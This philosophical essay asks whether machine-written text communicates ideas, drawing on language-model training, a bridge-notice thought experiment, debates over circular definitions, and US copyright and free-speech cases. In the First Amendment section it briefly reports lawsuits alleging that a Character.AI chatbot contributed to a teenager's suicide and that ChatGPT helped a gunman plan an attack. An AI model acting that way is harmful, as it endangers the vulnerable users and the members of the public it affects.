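# Communication, Thought and Machine-Written Text: Are Humans Still the Only Communicators of Ideas?

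## The dispute and the argument behind it

Machine-written text is text whose wording a program chose, whether or not a person prompted the program, checked the result or signed it. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022, such text has spread into emails, student essays, court filings and novels, and readers often cannot tell it from a person's work. Philosophers, writers and programmers disagree about whether it communicates anything. Some hold that it does not, because the words do not come from anyone with a thought to share. Others hold that a text communicates whatever a reader can learn from it, wherever the words came from.

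A reader who finds a good essay and learns afterwards that a program wrote it may wonder whether anyone has told them anything. This could have happened in July 2026 to any reader of *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), a defence of writing with AI in The Philosophers' Magazine. It argues that writing exists to communicate, and that words get their meaning from a shared public language, not from the mind of whoever produced them. In place of the expected line about the contributor, the essay ends with a note about ChatGPT 5.4, a model released that March, and the note mentions no human. A reader who followed the essay has certainly met an argument, but it is harder to say whether anyone put it to them.

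Daniel Kodsi, the editor of the magazine that published the essay by ChatGPT, had already defended the same view in his own name. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026), a reply by a teacher of academic writing, quotes him at length. One of his phrases, that the purpose of writing is "not to display the unaided workings of an individual mind", appears word for word in ChatGPT's essay. Perhaps, then, Kodsi told readers something through a program. Or perhaps nobody told them anything, and they came across a view that Kodsi happens to share.

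The answer can affect a writer's career. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods*, an acclaimed 2026 novel by Thélyson Orélien lost its eligibility for a French literary prize amid accusations that a program had generated much of it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue a passage, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given some text, it computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The likelihoods depend on very many numbers called weights, which no programmer sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the first stage, in which the model processes a huge number of examples over weeks or months. Whenever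 it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it would have done better.

The model this stage produces only continues text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes running GPT-2, a small model of this kind, on a laptop and typing "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the phrase instead of answering it, as though it came from the middle of a history book, and invented a politician who was the first president "to resign under fire".

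Developers then train the model further by showing it instructions with suitable responses and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Many current models also produce a series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually connect the model to the web, to files and to tools for running code, so that the system can look things up, test its results and revise them when a test fails. Piper told one such system, Claude Code, that a video game had crashed after Piper and the program had changed its code. The program found the newest screenshot on the computer, extracted the error message, and fixed the fault while Piper did other work, after which the game ran.

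People often argue that language models have no mind because of how they work. In 2025 the writer Tyler Austin Harper held that they produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper objects that this describes only the first stage of training. Some of Piper's readers answered that later training merely shifts the predictions. They are right that a finished model still emits one token after another by computed likelihood, but that doesn't settle whether the model thinks. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that training selects for prediction, which leaves open how the program predicts. Similarly, evolution selected human beings for reproducing, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction.

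Alexander also cites research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This method arose during training without anyone designing it. One may still deny that any of this is thinking, but not on the grounds that Claude only predicts the next word.

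### The argument in four steps

The case against machine-written text, put as tightly as it will go, runs like this:

1. To communicate an idea, the producer of the words must have the idea and mean to convey it.
2. Machines do not think, so they have no ideas to convey.
3. So machine-written text communicates no ideas.
4. So nobody should read or judge machine-written text as writing.

Few people defend all four together. The philosopher Scott Robbins and Inga Blundell come close to defending the first three. In *Losing Our Voice?* (2025), they write that with no intentional agent "there is no communication at all", that an AI has nothing to communicate because it has no desires, emotions or view, and that no increase in computing power will ever change this. The blogger TsviBT defends the practical part of the argument in the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), asking people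 not to share the output of large language models (LLMs) as if someone wrote it and advising against reading it that way. Some of TsviBT's reasons, though, concern reputation and answerability and would hold even if machines had minds.

The argument begins with the thinking-speaker requirement, the claim that an idea is communicated only if the producer of the words has it and means to convey it. The requirement is related to the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning in terms of a speaker's intentions. It is a conceptual claim, so no experiment on a machine could confirm or refute it. One can test it by asking whether it classifies clear cases correctly and whether anyone would have accepted it before there were machines to exclude.

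The claim that machines do not think is only partly empirical. Researchers can test whether a program keeps track of a fact, or corrects itself when the fact changes, but no experiment can show which of these abilities count as thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. One philosopher, Montemayor, denied that the model GPT-3 had any intention to communicate, since it had no goals of its own and took part in no shared activity. Another, Attah, replied that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense, because they choose within a system of options. Freire and colleagues see no strong evidence for the kind of agency that users attribute to these systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* covers a 2026 commentary in *Nature* whose four authors conclude that current systems are generally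 intelligent by reasonable standards. These two conclusions may be compatible, because a system might be intelligent and still mean nothing by its words. Robbins and Blundell call it a category mistake to say that AI communicates, so no evidence could count for or against their claim.

The two preceding claims do not by themselves show that machine-written text communicates no ideas. That conclusion also assumes that the program is the sole producer of the text. A warden who tells a program to write a polite notice about a closed bridge has the idea and means to convey it, even if the program supplies the wording. Robbins and Blundell allow for something like this when they grant that a person can rework a program's output until it counts as human expression. The argument also shifts between two meanings of "idea", which can be a mental event in one mind or a content that many minds can grasp,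 as two people can grasp the same theorem. If machines have no mental events, they cannot convey any to a reader, but it does not follow that the reader grasps no content.

The claim that nobody should read or judge the text as writing is a norm, and it does not follow from a claim about what communication is. The argument needs a further premise about what makes writing worth reading, roughly that a text is worth reading because it conveys its producer's ideas. That sounds right for some writing. In *The Breath of the Author*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) treats the palpable presence of another mind in the best writing as grounds for wariness about AI text. The writing teacher who answered Kodsi gives a different reason, which fits scholarship better. On this account, researchers publish to expose their work to correction by qualified peers, so it matters that the words came from the researcher's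 own mind even when every claim is true.

Neither reason covers everything that people read. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One is a two-thousand-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproved claim about sequences of whole numbers, and that anyone can check. The other is a set of first-person accounts of wartime abuses, collected from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a program turns out to have written both, the number is still as valuable as before, but the accounts are worthless. A real case similar to the number has since arisen. The Prindle Institute reports that in 2026 an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help, and whether a proof is good depends on its steps. So a premise strong enough to condemn all machine-written text condemns too much, while one limited to memoirs, letters or scholarship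 applies only to machine-written text of those kinds.

### Six notices on a footpath

Essays make poor test cases because too much varies between them, so it helps to use the same words in every case. Suppose a walker finds the sentence "The bridge is closed" on a post on a footpath. It might have got there in any of six ways.

| Notice | How the sentence came about | Human producer? | Does the producer think the bridge is closed and mean to say so? |
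|---|---|---|---|
| Hiker | A hiker saw the closed bridge and wrote the notice | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor | A sensor at the bridge detected the closure and printed a fixed sentence | No | No |
| Model with data | A language model received the sensor's reading and composed the sentence | No | Disputed |
| Model without data | A language model composed the sentence when a user asked for sample text | No | No |
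| Copyist | A person who cannot read the language copied the letters from another sheet | Yes | No |
| Wind | The wind blew loose letters together | No | No |

The two language models may be the same program, but one was given a reading to work from and the other was asked for an example. Even someone who firmly believes that machines think should answer "no" for the model without data, just as a teacher who writes "The cat is on the mat" on the board as an example is not telling the class about a cat.

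The copyist is the most difficult case. This person is human and thinks while copying, but does not think that the bridge is closed. Anyone who treats "human" and "thinking speaker" as equivalent therefore has to choose between them. If being human is enough, the copyist has communicated that the bridge is closed, but if the thought is necessary, the copyist has communicated nothing about the bridge. A thinking speaker need not be human, either. In a footnote, Robbins and Blundell count some animals among the agents that can communicate, although they conclude that only humans can.

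In The Lamp's *Ghosts and Dolls*, the theologian Paul J. Griffiths gives a reason not to dismiss the copyist as a freak. Griffiths argues that people produce greetings, professional patter and a good deal of practised writing without any accompanying thought, so a test that required such a thought would exclude most of what people say along with what machines produce. Griffiths considers the fair objection that fluent speakers, unlike the copyist, can usually explain afterwards what their words meant. He answers that speakers often cannot explain a chant or an endearment, and that everyone runs out of explanations sooner or later. Running out after three explanations still seems different from having none to begin with. The copyist has none, so the example holds whichever side is right about fluent speech.

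### Five questions in one

"Did it communicate anything?" bundles together several questions, and the notices answer them differently.

A notice informs the walker about the bridge if its presence depends on the state of the bridge. The notices from the hiker, the sensor and the model with data all meet this test. The sample text and the letters in the wind do not, because they would have read the same had the bridge been open. Whether the copyist's notice meets it depends on the sheet it was copied from.

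Do the words mean something? They form an English sentence, and a walker who knows English understands it the same way all six times, though some philosophers would refuse to call letters formed by the wind words.

The hiker meant the words, but nobody meant the ones the wind made. The sensor's message came from an engineer who wanted walkers to be warned whenever the bridge closed but never thought about this particular closure. For the model that had the reading, the meaning could have come from the same engineer, from whoever set the model up, or, if machines can mean things, from the model itself.

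The cases differ in whether anyone is responsible for the message. If the bridge was open all along, a walker who took a ten-mile detour has a complaint against the hiker, and probably against whoever runs the sensor, but not against the wind.

Whether it matters depends on what the reader wants. A walker who wants to get across before dark needs the notice to be reliable but need not care who wrote it. Someone searching for the missing hiker would very much want to know which of the six it was. The four-step argument goes straight from whether anyone meant the words to whether it matters, as if the other questions had no bearing on the answer.

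## Definitions that only humans can meet, and when they are circular

The four-step argument depends on what communication is. Anyone can reach its conclusion by defining communication so that no program could ever do it, but they learn nothing about programs by doing so.

### What makes a definition circular

In the narrowest sense, a definition is circular if it explains a word by means of the same word, as "communication is the communicating of ideas" does. The circularity that matters in this dispute is harder to spot, and occurs when a definition assumes the answer to the question it is used to settle. Suppose a critic argues that communication is people sharing ideas, that a program is not a person, and that programs therefore do not communicate. The argument is valid, but someone who wonders whether programs communicate has no reason to accept the word "people" in the definition, since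 it already rules programs out.

Whether a definition is circular therefore depends on how someone uses it. The US National Communication Association describes its discipline as the study of how people use messages to generate meanings. That is a sensible way to divide up university departments, and it is circular only if someone cites it as evidence about machines. A definition can also be narrow without being circular. If breathing means drawing air into lungs, most fish do not breathe, and anyone can check this by examining their anatomy.

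### Four ways of keeping machines out

The simplest way to write a definition that only humans can meet is to include "human" or "person" in it, then conclude from the definition that machines don't qualify. The philosopher Paul Ziff did this more openly than most in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959). Ziff wrote that robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and may voice apologies but will not literally make any. His reason was that only persons can do these things and robots, by hypothesis, are not persons, which settles in advance whether a robot could reason.

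A circular definition is harder to spot when it replaces "human" with an adjective such as "real", "genuine" or "true". These words can be meaningful, since a laboratory can test whether leather is genuine, but they are empty when the writer has no test in mind apart from being human. In a footnote to *There is no such thing as human-generated text*, the blogger Nick Drozd doubts that any current AI is intelligent "in any meaningful sense", but never explains which senses are meaningful. A commenter in a forum thread begun by Banno (2025), *How to use AI effectively to do philosophy*, predicts that even an AI that behaves exactly like a person will never have the unified core of experience that persons have. The commenter may be right, since many philosophers think that experience need not show in behaviour. But then the commenter cannot see it in other people's behaviour either, and appears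 to grant it to them because they are people.

Sometimes writers state a test, then replace it once machines pass. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the historian Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer learned to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics of AI said that this was not thinking. People now call this the AI effect. It resembles the move that the philosopher Antony Flew called "no true Scotsman". In his example, a Scotsman insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime, and when he learns that a man from Aberdeen has committed it, he answers that no *true* Scotsman would.

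Not every change of criterion is a "no true Scotsman" argument. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue challenged the world champion in 1996, he told The New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Hofstadter could be making a "no true Scotsman" argument here, but he could also be reporting a discovery, because Deep Blue won its games by searching through huge numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Skill at chess had been a sign of general ability in people, but it turned out to be an unreliable sign in machines. Changing the criterion is legitimate if the writer can explain what the old test failed to measure and would apply the new one to humans too.

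Language has been treated as the mark of the human for longer. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace the idea from Aristotle, for whom only humans had *logos* (word or reason), to the tree of Porphyry, a diagram that teachers used to introduce logic from the third century to the nineteenth, with humans as the rational animals as an example of correct classification. Now that chatbots handle language about as well as people do, Pothos and Widdows say the remaining difference is that chatbots lack a body and apparently lack awareness. They don't seem to be changing the definition to protect human uniqueness, as in the Scotsman fallacy, because they apply the same requirements to animals, conclude that many animals meet all of them except complex language, and give up the claim that human intelligence is different in kind.

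Finally, a writer may openly stipulate that a word applies only to humans, and explain why. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, by the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025), comes close to this. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour, so an abacus or an alarm clock can qualify. The definition is meant to make visible the people whose work the machinery hides. In a table of typical vocabulary, Guest places "cognition", "reason" and "thought" on the human side and "algorithm", "automation" and "generative" on the machine side. Stipulating definitions is not a fallacy, and Guest approvingly quotes the remark that definitions "have no inherent truth". For the same reason, the table is not evidence that programs do not reason.

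Guest also accuses the other side of begging the question, arguing that researchers who give neural networks psychological tests assume that the networks have a psychological standing comparable to that of living organisms. This seems half right. A researcher can give a program a memory test without assuming that it remembers anything, because it may fail. But a researcher who infers from equal scores that the program does the task the way a person does has assumed the point at issue, as the chess example shows.

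### A two-part test, and Ted Chiang's definition

Two checks will usually expose a human-only definition that is presented as neutral. The first is whether one can state it without the word "human" or a stand-in for it. The second is whether people who use it apply it evenly, excluding humans who fail it and admitting non-humans who pass it. The copyist from the six notices, who wrote "The bridge is closed" without understanding a word, is a useful test case for the second check.

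| Definition of communicating | Can one state it without "human"? | Does it exclude humans who fail? | Does it admit non-humans who pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sharing ideas | No | Yes, anyone who shares no idea | No |
| Conveying genuine thought, with "genuine" unexplained | Only in wording | Nobody can tell who fails | Nobody can tell who passes |
| Using words or other signs with an intention to communicate | Yes | Yes, the copyist | Yes, a dog, or a machine with intentions |
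| Producing something that readers find useful | Yes | Yes, the writer of a useless letter | Yes, even the wind |

Defining communication as "people sharing ideas" does no harm until someone uses it to argue that machines can't communicate. The argument is then circular, because the definition already limits communication to people. Requiring "genuine thought" is worse, because it seems to set a standard but gives readers no way to apply it. If someone defined genuine thought as, say, thought that its owner can revise when given a reason, the definition might well avoid circularity.

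The definition by intention is adapted from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a New Yorker essay from August 2024, Chiang held that language is by definition a system of communication and requires an intention to communicate. The phrase "by definition" invites suspicion, as does his use of it to conclude that ChatGPT is not really using language when it produces "I'm happy to see you".

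Chiang's definition is demanding but not circular. Chiang grants that a dog or a child too young to talk can communicate happiness at seeing someone, because both have something to convey. The definition excludes words that a human produces without intending to convey anything. Machines are not ruled out as such, since Chiang accepts in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that people could in theory build digital entities with subjective experience because no physical law forbids it. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about such entities, which have their own preferences and whose human keepers owe them something in return.

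Whether today's programs fail the definition remains open, and Chiang's case is weaker on this point. He compares a language model to a printer that produces bumper stickers reading "Baby don't hurt me". A better printer is no closer to feeling pain. The comparison correctly shows that words about a feeling are not enough to show that the feeling is there. It does not show that the program lacks intentions, because a printer reproduces whatever sentence someone sends it, whereas a language model composes a different one for each situation. Chiang also told Crockett in January 2025 that language models reason no more than a telephone switchboard does, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs that language models have produced since. But a system might reason well and still want nothing, so the proofs do not refute his claim about intention.

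Chiang's definition is arguably too strict, because it excludes the sensor's notice, which would keep a walker off a broken bridge. Many animal signals raise a similar problem, since they seem to work without any intention. But a definition that is too strict can be challenged with counterexamples.

### In defence of human-centred concepts

The test assumes that we can separate a concept from the humans it was first applied to, but there is a serious case against that assumption. In section 360 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone protesting that a machine surely cannot think, and he denies that this is an empirical statement. In his view, we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one.

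For Wittgenstein, children learn the word "think" among people who hesitate over a chess move, change their minds, and blush at having forgotten a name, not by inspecting an inner process and labelling it. The word gets its meaning from that whole pattern of life. On this view, somebody who demands a definition of thinking that leaves human beings out, and then looks for machines that satisfy it, has separated the word from the setting that gave it a use. Critics of machine-written text could say the same of "tell" and "mean". They would be describing how the words are used, without assuming their conclusion.

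Ziff's better arguments give some reasons why machines might be too unlike us. Ziff held that only living creatures can have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism, which can break down but cannot die. Ziff also pointed out that a robot's behaviour depends on its programming. A programmer could make one robot act tired after lifting a piano and another act tired after lifting a feather, so when a robot acts tired, we learn something about its programmer but nothing about the robot. Likewise, developers can train a chatbot to describe itself as lonely or to deny having any feelings, and either way a user learns mainly what the developers chose.

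The philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff in the same year. If Genesis were literally true, he argued, Adam and Eve would be artefacts that God made to a design, yet nobody would conclude that they were not alive or felt nothing. So having a maker does not by itself show that something lacks life or feeling. Being open to reprogramming does not show this either. If surgeons learned to rewrite a person's character, people would be alarmed, but they would not conclude that the patient had never been tired.

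In "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964), Hilary Putnam imagined a robot that is psychologically isomorphic to a human being, meaning that the same psychological theory is true of both. The robot's states cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the same pattern as ours, though its parts are made of something else. Putnam argued that the ordinary use of the word "conscious" doesn't settle whether such a robot is conscious, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He preferred to extend the concept to the robot, because discriminating by whether a body has soft or hard parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Alan Turing had likewise refused, in 1950, to settle whether machines think by surveying how people use the word "think".

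Putnam's reply works against Ziff's appeal to what robots are made of. It does not show that ChatGPT thinks, since nobody has shown that a language model shares the organisation of a human mind, and it plainly lacks much of what goes with having one. The reply does not refute Wittgenstein either, because section 360 does not restrict thinking to humans. The words "and what is like one" leave room for non-humans, and Wittgenstein adds that we also say of dolls, and no doubt of spirits, that they think. But the section gives no rule for deciding which likenesses count. A language model is like a person in conversation, but it has no childhood or face and does not eat. Someone who thinks these differences matter more than the likeness has to say why they matter for the use in hand. Hunger may well matter to whether a program can be lonely, but it is hard to see how it affects whether a program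 can report that a bridge is closed.

### The same mistake on the other side

Defenders of machine-written text can also try to settle the question by definition. In the thread that Banno began, another commenter argues that "saying" is only arranging words in an intelligible way, and concludes that it is too late to deny that AI says things. Programs do arrange words intelligibly, but the dispute is about whether saying something takes more than that. The commenter's definition therefore assumes its answer, as "people sharing ideas" did when it ruled programs out.

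Drozd's more ingenious version defines a text as nothing more than a finite sequence of words. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows about 10³⁰⁰ texts of up to a hundred words, and in principle one could list them all. On this view, whoever writes a text, human or machine, only finds an item already on the list, so how they found it is irrelevant to the text.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the list is a poor model of what readers rely on. It contains both "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is open", along with every other short falsehood about the bridge, so nobody could learn from it whether the bridge is safe to cross. A notice on a post is informative because that sentence was selected over the alternatives, in good cases because of the bridge's condition. A text's history is therefore part of what makes it worth believing, even for a reader who only wants to cross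 the river. Drozd is right that the history doesn't matter when the text is enough to prove the claim, as with a number that disproves a conjecture.

The definition of communicating as producing something useful has a looser form of the same fault. It passes both parts of the test above because that test is designed to catch definitions that only humans can meet, and almost anything can meet this one. If the wind happened to spell out a warning while a bridge was closed, a walker might find that useful, and a fallen tree across the path would be even more useful. If the wind and the tree communicate, then it is safe to claim that AI output does too, but the claim no longer distinguishes AI output from much else.

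An enthusiast for AI images asked Chiang to suppose that AI could make better art than humans, and then to say whether people should reject it just to protect artists' jobs. Chiang told Crockett that this framing "assumes the conclusion". That is true if, as Chiang believes, it makes no sense to call art better without considering how it was made. But the enthusiast evidently meant art that a viewer could judge to be better from the picture alone, and could have accused Chiang of assuming a conclusion too. Each relied on a definition that the other had not accepted, and they had not yet disagreed about any particular picture.

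### What remains when the word is gone

Arguments like that one are common, and philosophers have worked out a way to handle them. The standard example in David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) is one that William James made famous. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once the people arguing see the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

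Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what an expression means. To test for this, one bans the expression and asks the parties to state, in other words, something they still disagree about whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute has substance and they should pursue that part of it. Otherwise it is verbal, though Chalmers allows an exception for a few concepts so basic that no other words express them. When two people give rival answers to "What is X?", one can also replace X with two terms, X-1 and X-2, one for each person's definition, and see whether they still disagree about either.

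A critic says that the notice a language model composed after receiving the sensor's reading communicates nothing to the walker, and a defender says that it communicates that the bridge is closed. Both claims can be restated without "communicate", and without "tell" or "inform", which would bring the same idea back. Here, *communicate-1* means producing words with the intention that a reader learn something from them. *Communicate-2* means producing words that depend on some fact in such a way that a reader can learn the fact from them.

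The critic and the defender now agree about a great deal. Both accept that the notice communicates-2, because its wording depended on the state of the bridge. They agree that the sensor with its fixed sentence also communicates-2 but does not communicate-1, unless one traces the intention back to its engineer. They agree that the sample sentence, which the same model composed without any reading, does neither. The critic can also accept that the walker should turn back. If the defender only ever meant communicate-2, they have nothing left to dispute.

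The dispute continues if the defender thinks that the model also communicates-1. The two then disagree about whether the model intended anything, and "intend" is as ambiguous as the word they have just given up, so they should ban it too. Experiments could test some of what remains, such as whether the model would reword the notice if it learned that most walkers there read only Welsh, and whether it would correct the notice without a fresh request when the reading changed. If it did both, the critic might give way, or might reply that none of this matters because the model does not *care* whether anyone falls in the river. That is a different disagreement, about feeling or consciousness, and here the two may have reached one of Chalmers's basic concepts, which cannot be put in other words. They may also disagree about who should answer to the walker if the notice is wrong, and no fact about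 the model's inner workings will settle that alone.

Someone may still ask which of the two is *really* communication. Chalmers answers that this is a question about how a community uses a word. Linguists can study it, but once people agree on everything else about the notice, the answer tells them nothing more about the bridge, the model or the walker. He recommends asking what role one wants communication to play, and then what can play it. A hiking club that wants reliable warnings needs communicate-2, while someone waiting for a letter from an old friend wants communicate-1 and would feel cheated by anything else.

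This kind of diagnosis is easy to abuse. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that it should be declared over. That would be premature for the model with data, since only part of that dispute is verbal. Chalmers himself also lists cases where a word matters even after everybody agrees on the facts, because whether it applies has consequences for people. His examples include "marriage" and "murder". Courts have recently had to decide whether "author" and "speech" apply.

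### Who counts as an author in US copyright law

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its author and, according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, stated on the form that a machine had created the work autonomously. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

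The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges worked out the meaning from how the Act uses the word. Under the Act, the author is the first owner of the copyright, and a machine cannot own property. The length of protection depends on the author's life, certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and a transfer of ownership requires a signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The court concluded that the Act requires a work to be authored in the first instance by a human being. It added that this does not stop people from registering work they make with the help of AI.

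This definition fails the two-part test because "human" is the whole content of the rule, but it is not circular. The judges asked whom Congress meant to reward and found that a reward of that kind can only go to someone who can own things, die and leave heirs. They did not set out to decide whether the Creativity Machine was creative, or infer from the rule that it wasn't. The court observed that humans might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, and that Congress could deal with that when it happened. One argument in the opinion does depend on a contested view of machines. The Act defines a joint work partly by its authors' intentions, and the court remarked that machines have no minds and intend nothing. The result would be the same without that remark.

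The rule also does not make every human writer an author. A person who only copies a text is not its author, because copyright protects only original work.

The full appeals court refused to rehear Thaler's case, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a law firm's note, holds that the refusal in effect applies the human authorship requirement nationwide and that any change will now probably have to come from Congress. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) stresses that the justices can still take up the requirement in a later case. This second reading is legally sounder, since refusing to hear a case does not endorse the decision below. In practice,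 though, the Copyright Office follows the requirement everywhere.

The case did not resolve the harder question of how much a person must contribute before a work made with AI counts as that person's own, which is still unsettled. Thaler had insisted that the machine was the author and so, as Knobbe Martens explains, gave up the argument that he was. Most disputes about machine-written essays involve contributions from both a person and a machine, as do the cases that scholarly journals face under their own human-author rules.

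### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The US First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and AI companies have begun to invoke it when people sue them over what a chatbot wrote. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's maker in a federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, who had been talking to the chatbot for months, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a right to receive.

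In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's LLM was speech. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had compared its product to other media that the courts protect, but Conway replied that similarity was not enough and that what mattered was *how* the product was similar.

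The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, accused the judge of begging the question because her wording "presumes non-expressiveness". Her phrase "strung together" is unfriendly, but the company was asking the court to throw out the case, and a judge can find its argument incomplete without assuming the opposite. The law professor Eric Goldman, who is scathing about the decision in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that the order's heading limits the refusal to "at this stage". The judge also asked which shared feature earns protection, and anyone should ask that of an argument from likeness, including Wittgenstein's.

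Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, write that the judge accepted neither the free-speech argument nor the company's claim that it offered a service, not a product. They omit that, as Goldman reports, she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights as listeners. So "speech", like "communicate", needs to be separated into different senses. It can mean someone's expression, which requires a speaker, or whatever an audience has a right to receive, even if the speaker has no rights.

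Lawyers who defend First Amendment protection for chatbots mostly rely on the rights of the audience. At a September 2026 panel on Capitol Hill (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026), the moderator read out his wife's question about AI and free speech, "But it's not people?" Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, agreed that a language model is no more a person than a video camera is. But he said the amendment protects speech, and that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, a Greek who died long before the amendment existed. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that robots have no First Amendment rights and that their users do. Because these arguments rest on the rights of people, the panel did not have to decide whether a program means what it writes.

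Stanger and Schneier think this lets a chatbot's maker blame the machine or the user when the output does harm, then claim the same output as protected speech when someone tries to hold the maker responsible. They argue that the First Amendment presumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. This is doubtful as a description of current law, because American courts protect the speech of corporations, which nobody can jail. It makes more sense as a proposal with a stated purpose, and they do propose that the companies that build or deploy a system should be liable for its output unless a human adopts that output as their own. A legislature could enact this without any theory of machine thought.

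No higher court will review Conway's order. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had settled, and the court then dismissed and closed the case (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). The company declared bankruptcy that October, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Conway's view therefore remains that of one trial judge at an early stage, and Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. Other courts now face the question. Elon Musk's company xAI has told a federal court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech, according to Stanger and Schneier. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow says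 that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

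## Communication without intention: information, signals and receivers

Judges can decide who has rights in a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot means any of it. Engineers, biologists and sociologists have likewise built theories of communication that leave out the producer's mind, most of them before chatbots existed. These theories differ on what matters instead, so they classify the six notices about the bridge differently.

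### Information: what a notice does to the odds

In 1948 the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory with a paper on sending messages accurately over noisy lines. He set meaning aside, because the engineer's job is the same even if the message is nonsense. In his theory, the less predictable a message is, the more information it carries. In *Language Machinery*, Gibson (2023) describes a game in which Shannon had his wife Mary guess a passage from a detective story letter by letter. She got 89 of 129 letters right. The letters she could easily guess carried little information, and those that were harder to guess carried more.

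The mathematician Warren Weaver explained the theory to a wider public in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949). He imagined a sender with only two possible messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". Choosing between them takes one bit, however long the Bible is, because a single on-off switch can encode the choice. Choosing among sixteen messages would take four bits. Weaver defined communication as everything by which "one mind may affect another", but added that a broader definition might sometimes be better, to cover equipment that tracks an aeroplane and so affects the missile chasing it.

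Weaver also sorted the problems of communication into three levels. Level A concerns how accurately the symbols arrive, Level B how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and Level C how effectively they change what the receiver does. Shannon's mathematics applies directly only to Level A. All six notices do equally well at Level A, since a walker can read every one, and at Level C each can turn a walker back. They differ at Level B, which Weaver explained as a comparison between the receiver's interpretation and the sender's intended meaning, because the wind had no intended meaning to compare.

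Weaver insisted that information in Shannon's sense belongs to a whole situation, not to a single message. To measure the information in a single notice, philosophers use a close relative of Shannon's measure. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities. Suppose that the bridge is closed on 10% of days, and that the notice appears on 95% of closed days and 5% of open days. Over 1,000 days, the notice would be expected to appear on 95 closed days and 45 open days. Seeing it therefore raises the probability that the bridge is closed from 10% to about 68%.

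| | Notice on the post | No notice | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Bridge open | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All days | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

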